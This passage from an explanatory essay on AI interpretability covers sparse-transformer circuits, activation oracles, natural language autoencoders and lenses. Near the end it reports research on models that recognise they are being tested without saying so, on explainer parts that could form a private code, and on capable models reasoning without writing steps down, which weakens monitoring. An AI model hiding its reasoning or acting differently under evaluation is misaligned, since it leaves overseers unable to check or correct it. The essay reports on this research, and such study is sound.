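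The smallest circuits are easy to follow. In the circuit that closes a quotation, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

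Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model will close too few brackets on long nested lists, because the average falls as the list grows. Suppose the signal is 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else, and the threshold is 0.15. If a nested list has two opening brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar capability.

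Gao, Rajaram and colleagues chose these examples because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even among these, the bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Six of its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread across several nodes that also do other jobs.

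### What happened as the sparse models grew

With the number of layers and the number of nonzero weights held fixed, wider models had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. One reason is that a bigger network has more places to put the same number of connections. Specifying where $L_0$ nonzero weights go among $N$ parameters takes roughly $L_0\log_2 N$ bits, so a tenfold increase in $N$ adds about 3.3 bits for each nonzero weight. Each neuron in a wider model also has fewer connections on average.

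This fits the crowding explanation, in which extra width gives features more room. It also shows that the total number of parameters can be a poor measure of how much there is to search, since a zero weight needs no explanation. Adding nonzero weights at a fixed total size led to the usual trade-off, improving performance but making circuits larger.

Similarly, longer training lowered the loss on Python code but generally made the circuits larger, even though the network's size stayed the same. This is some evidence that capability makes networks harder to explain long before they surpass people, although the effect here is on circuit size, not on whether anyone can grasp a concept.

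Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found it difficult to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar capability, in training and in use, so they are unlikely ever to match the best commercial models. The researchers hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use the results to guide what they look for in dense models. Even then, they expect complex behaviour to produce very large circuits, and they accept that capable models might do some tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

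They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", small networks that translate activity between the two models at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that records the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to output the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that a sparse model can help people find and change a feature in a dense one, but they don't show that the two models use the same complete circuit.

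The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. The comparison includes a sparse and a dense model both trained on SimpleStories, which suggests that simple training text alone doesn't make weights easy to explain.

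### A redesigned InceptionV1

Cammarata makes the most dramatic claim about design, after retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The first people to study the original network could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata judges 99–100% of them easy to interpret in the redesigned version, which has the same size and training data. Versions spanning a 300-fold range in size were also broadly readable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, so one neuron might cover many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each.

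If other people confirm these judgements, design can greatly change how readable a network is, even at a fixed size and breadth of training. Capability may have changed too, since the improvements were meant to help the network learn. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A test in which people rate neurons without knowing which version of the network they come from would be more convincing.

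The original InceptionV1 was fairly readable overall, since it ranked first of the 835 networks in the 2024 comparison. Perhaps its readable units are mostly in earlier layers, or the comparison used a more lenient standard than Cammarata did.

### Changing the explainer

Hubinger suspected, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, that the final fall in Olah's curve is "just an artifact of using a human overseer", in which case a stronger explainer might remove it. This idea is easier to test than the other explanations in one respect, because if a different tool produces a better explanation of the same network, the improvement can't be due to the network's breadth of training, capability or size.

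OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL found that more capable explainers got higher scores. Cammarata notes that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable in that study, even by its most generous measure, compared with an estimated 90% or so of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. But the two figures come from different networks as well as different tools. In a 2026 forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's methods work on models whose designs are secret.

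Describing what a neuron adds to the model's output, rather than when it is active, can also help. Shone and Dunlap did this for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the word "John", but an existing automated description of when it is active never mentions "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in only about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Describing only the inputs that activate these neurons could make many of them look less coherent than they are.

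### Translating activity into text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model that had learned to play a word game. The model had to help the user guess a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the word from the model's activity.

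Oracles learn from questions with known answers, from classification tasks, and from predicting the text before or after a piece of activity. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more varied training data consistently improved the oracles' answers. But researchers can write training questions only when they already know something about what the activity contains.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this restriction. Their method uses two language models. The first, $V$, receives a layer's activity $h$ and writes a text $z$. The second, $R$, sees only the text and has to reconstruct the activity. They train both models to reduce the average error $L$, and measure the result by the share of variation that $R$ recovers:

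$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2 ,\qquad \text{share recovered}=1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activity, and the share works like the $r^2$ of the chess probes.

When the researchers started both models as plain copies of the one under study, $V$ wrote nonsense, so they first trained $V$ on summaries of the text that the original model had been reading. This typically gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

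The method has already helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker, often well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

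We can't yet tell from natural language autoencoders how much a stronger explainer helps, because their two parts have the same design as the model they explain ($R$ uses only its earlier layers), so a larger model gets a larger explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative during training for three Claude models, but comparing those models would change the target and the explainer together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to explain one model with explainers of several sizes, then use one explainer on several models.

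### Fluent but false explanations

A stronger explainer can also write a more convincing false account. Natural language autoencoders often invent details, such as a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens. Anyone can check a claim about the passage by reading it, but there is no comparable text for checking a claim about what the model is representing.

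Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is true, because $V$ and $R$ learn together and could develop a private code. $L$ doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. In practice, the initial training on summaries and an added penalty kept the text readable, though it could still be false.

One way to test an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it was preparing to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They used $R$ to turn both versions back into activity and added the difference $\Delta$ to the model:

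$$h\;\to\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. A failure is hard to interpret because the explanation might be false, the plan might be in another layer, or $R$ might have reconstructed it badly.

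*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can mislead people even when every answer is correct, because it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the model's activity and work out the answer from that text. Suppose a user mentions night shifts and patients, and an oracle reports that the model represents the user as a nurse. The model may have made this inference, or it may only have stored the words and the oracle made the inference. A more capable oracle is better at such inferences, so it could score higher without revealing any more about the model. The secret-word game is a fair test only if the conversation doesn't give the oracle enough clues to guess the word.

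Researchers can also vary the situation and check whether the explanations change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study whether Claude represents a conversation as a test without saying so. Their explanations mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. This supports the method in general but doesn't prove that any single explanation is true.

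*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) makes an explainer's output easier to check by having it write examples instead of claims. Given a direction in a model's activity, the explainer writes text that should strongly activate that direction, and anyone can check this by running the model on the text. On Qwen3.6-27B, the method recovered unseen activity better than a natural language autoencoder and produced text that activated 89% of features taken from a sparse autoencoder. But a person still has to work out what the examples have in common, and can get it wrong.

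A "lens" gives an explainer less freedom to invent because it uses a fixed calculation to turn activity from a middle layer into a list of words that the activity tends to promote. This prevents detailed false stories, but the list doesn't show how the words are related. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. It discards the noisiest data used to build the lens and filters out spurious words.

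### How large are these effects?

The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size is large even compared with the effect of growth in ordinary models. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model, which has around 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, needs about twenty times as many neurons per token. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that design can matter about as much as a very large change in size. However, the reduction applies to simple tasks in small models, and nobody has shown that it would hold at the size of the largest Gemma.

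The gains from better explainers are harder to put into one number. Translating activity into text makes it much easier to read, but the text leaves out 20–40% of the variation in a single layer. It also describes what the activity contains but not how the network computed it. For example, a reader could learn that Claude is already representing "rabbit" for the end of a line without learning which components produced that word.

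Anthropic's priorities reflect this difference. Lindsey reports that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have been difficult to produce, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such translation tools on its production models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards more immediately practical work.

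Lindsey also describes a way capability is making the explainer's job harder. People can often follow a language model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes before an answer, but more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The unwritten reasoning could still be made of familiar concepts, but people can find it only by looking at the model's internal activity.
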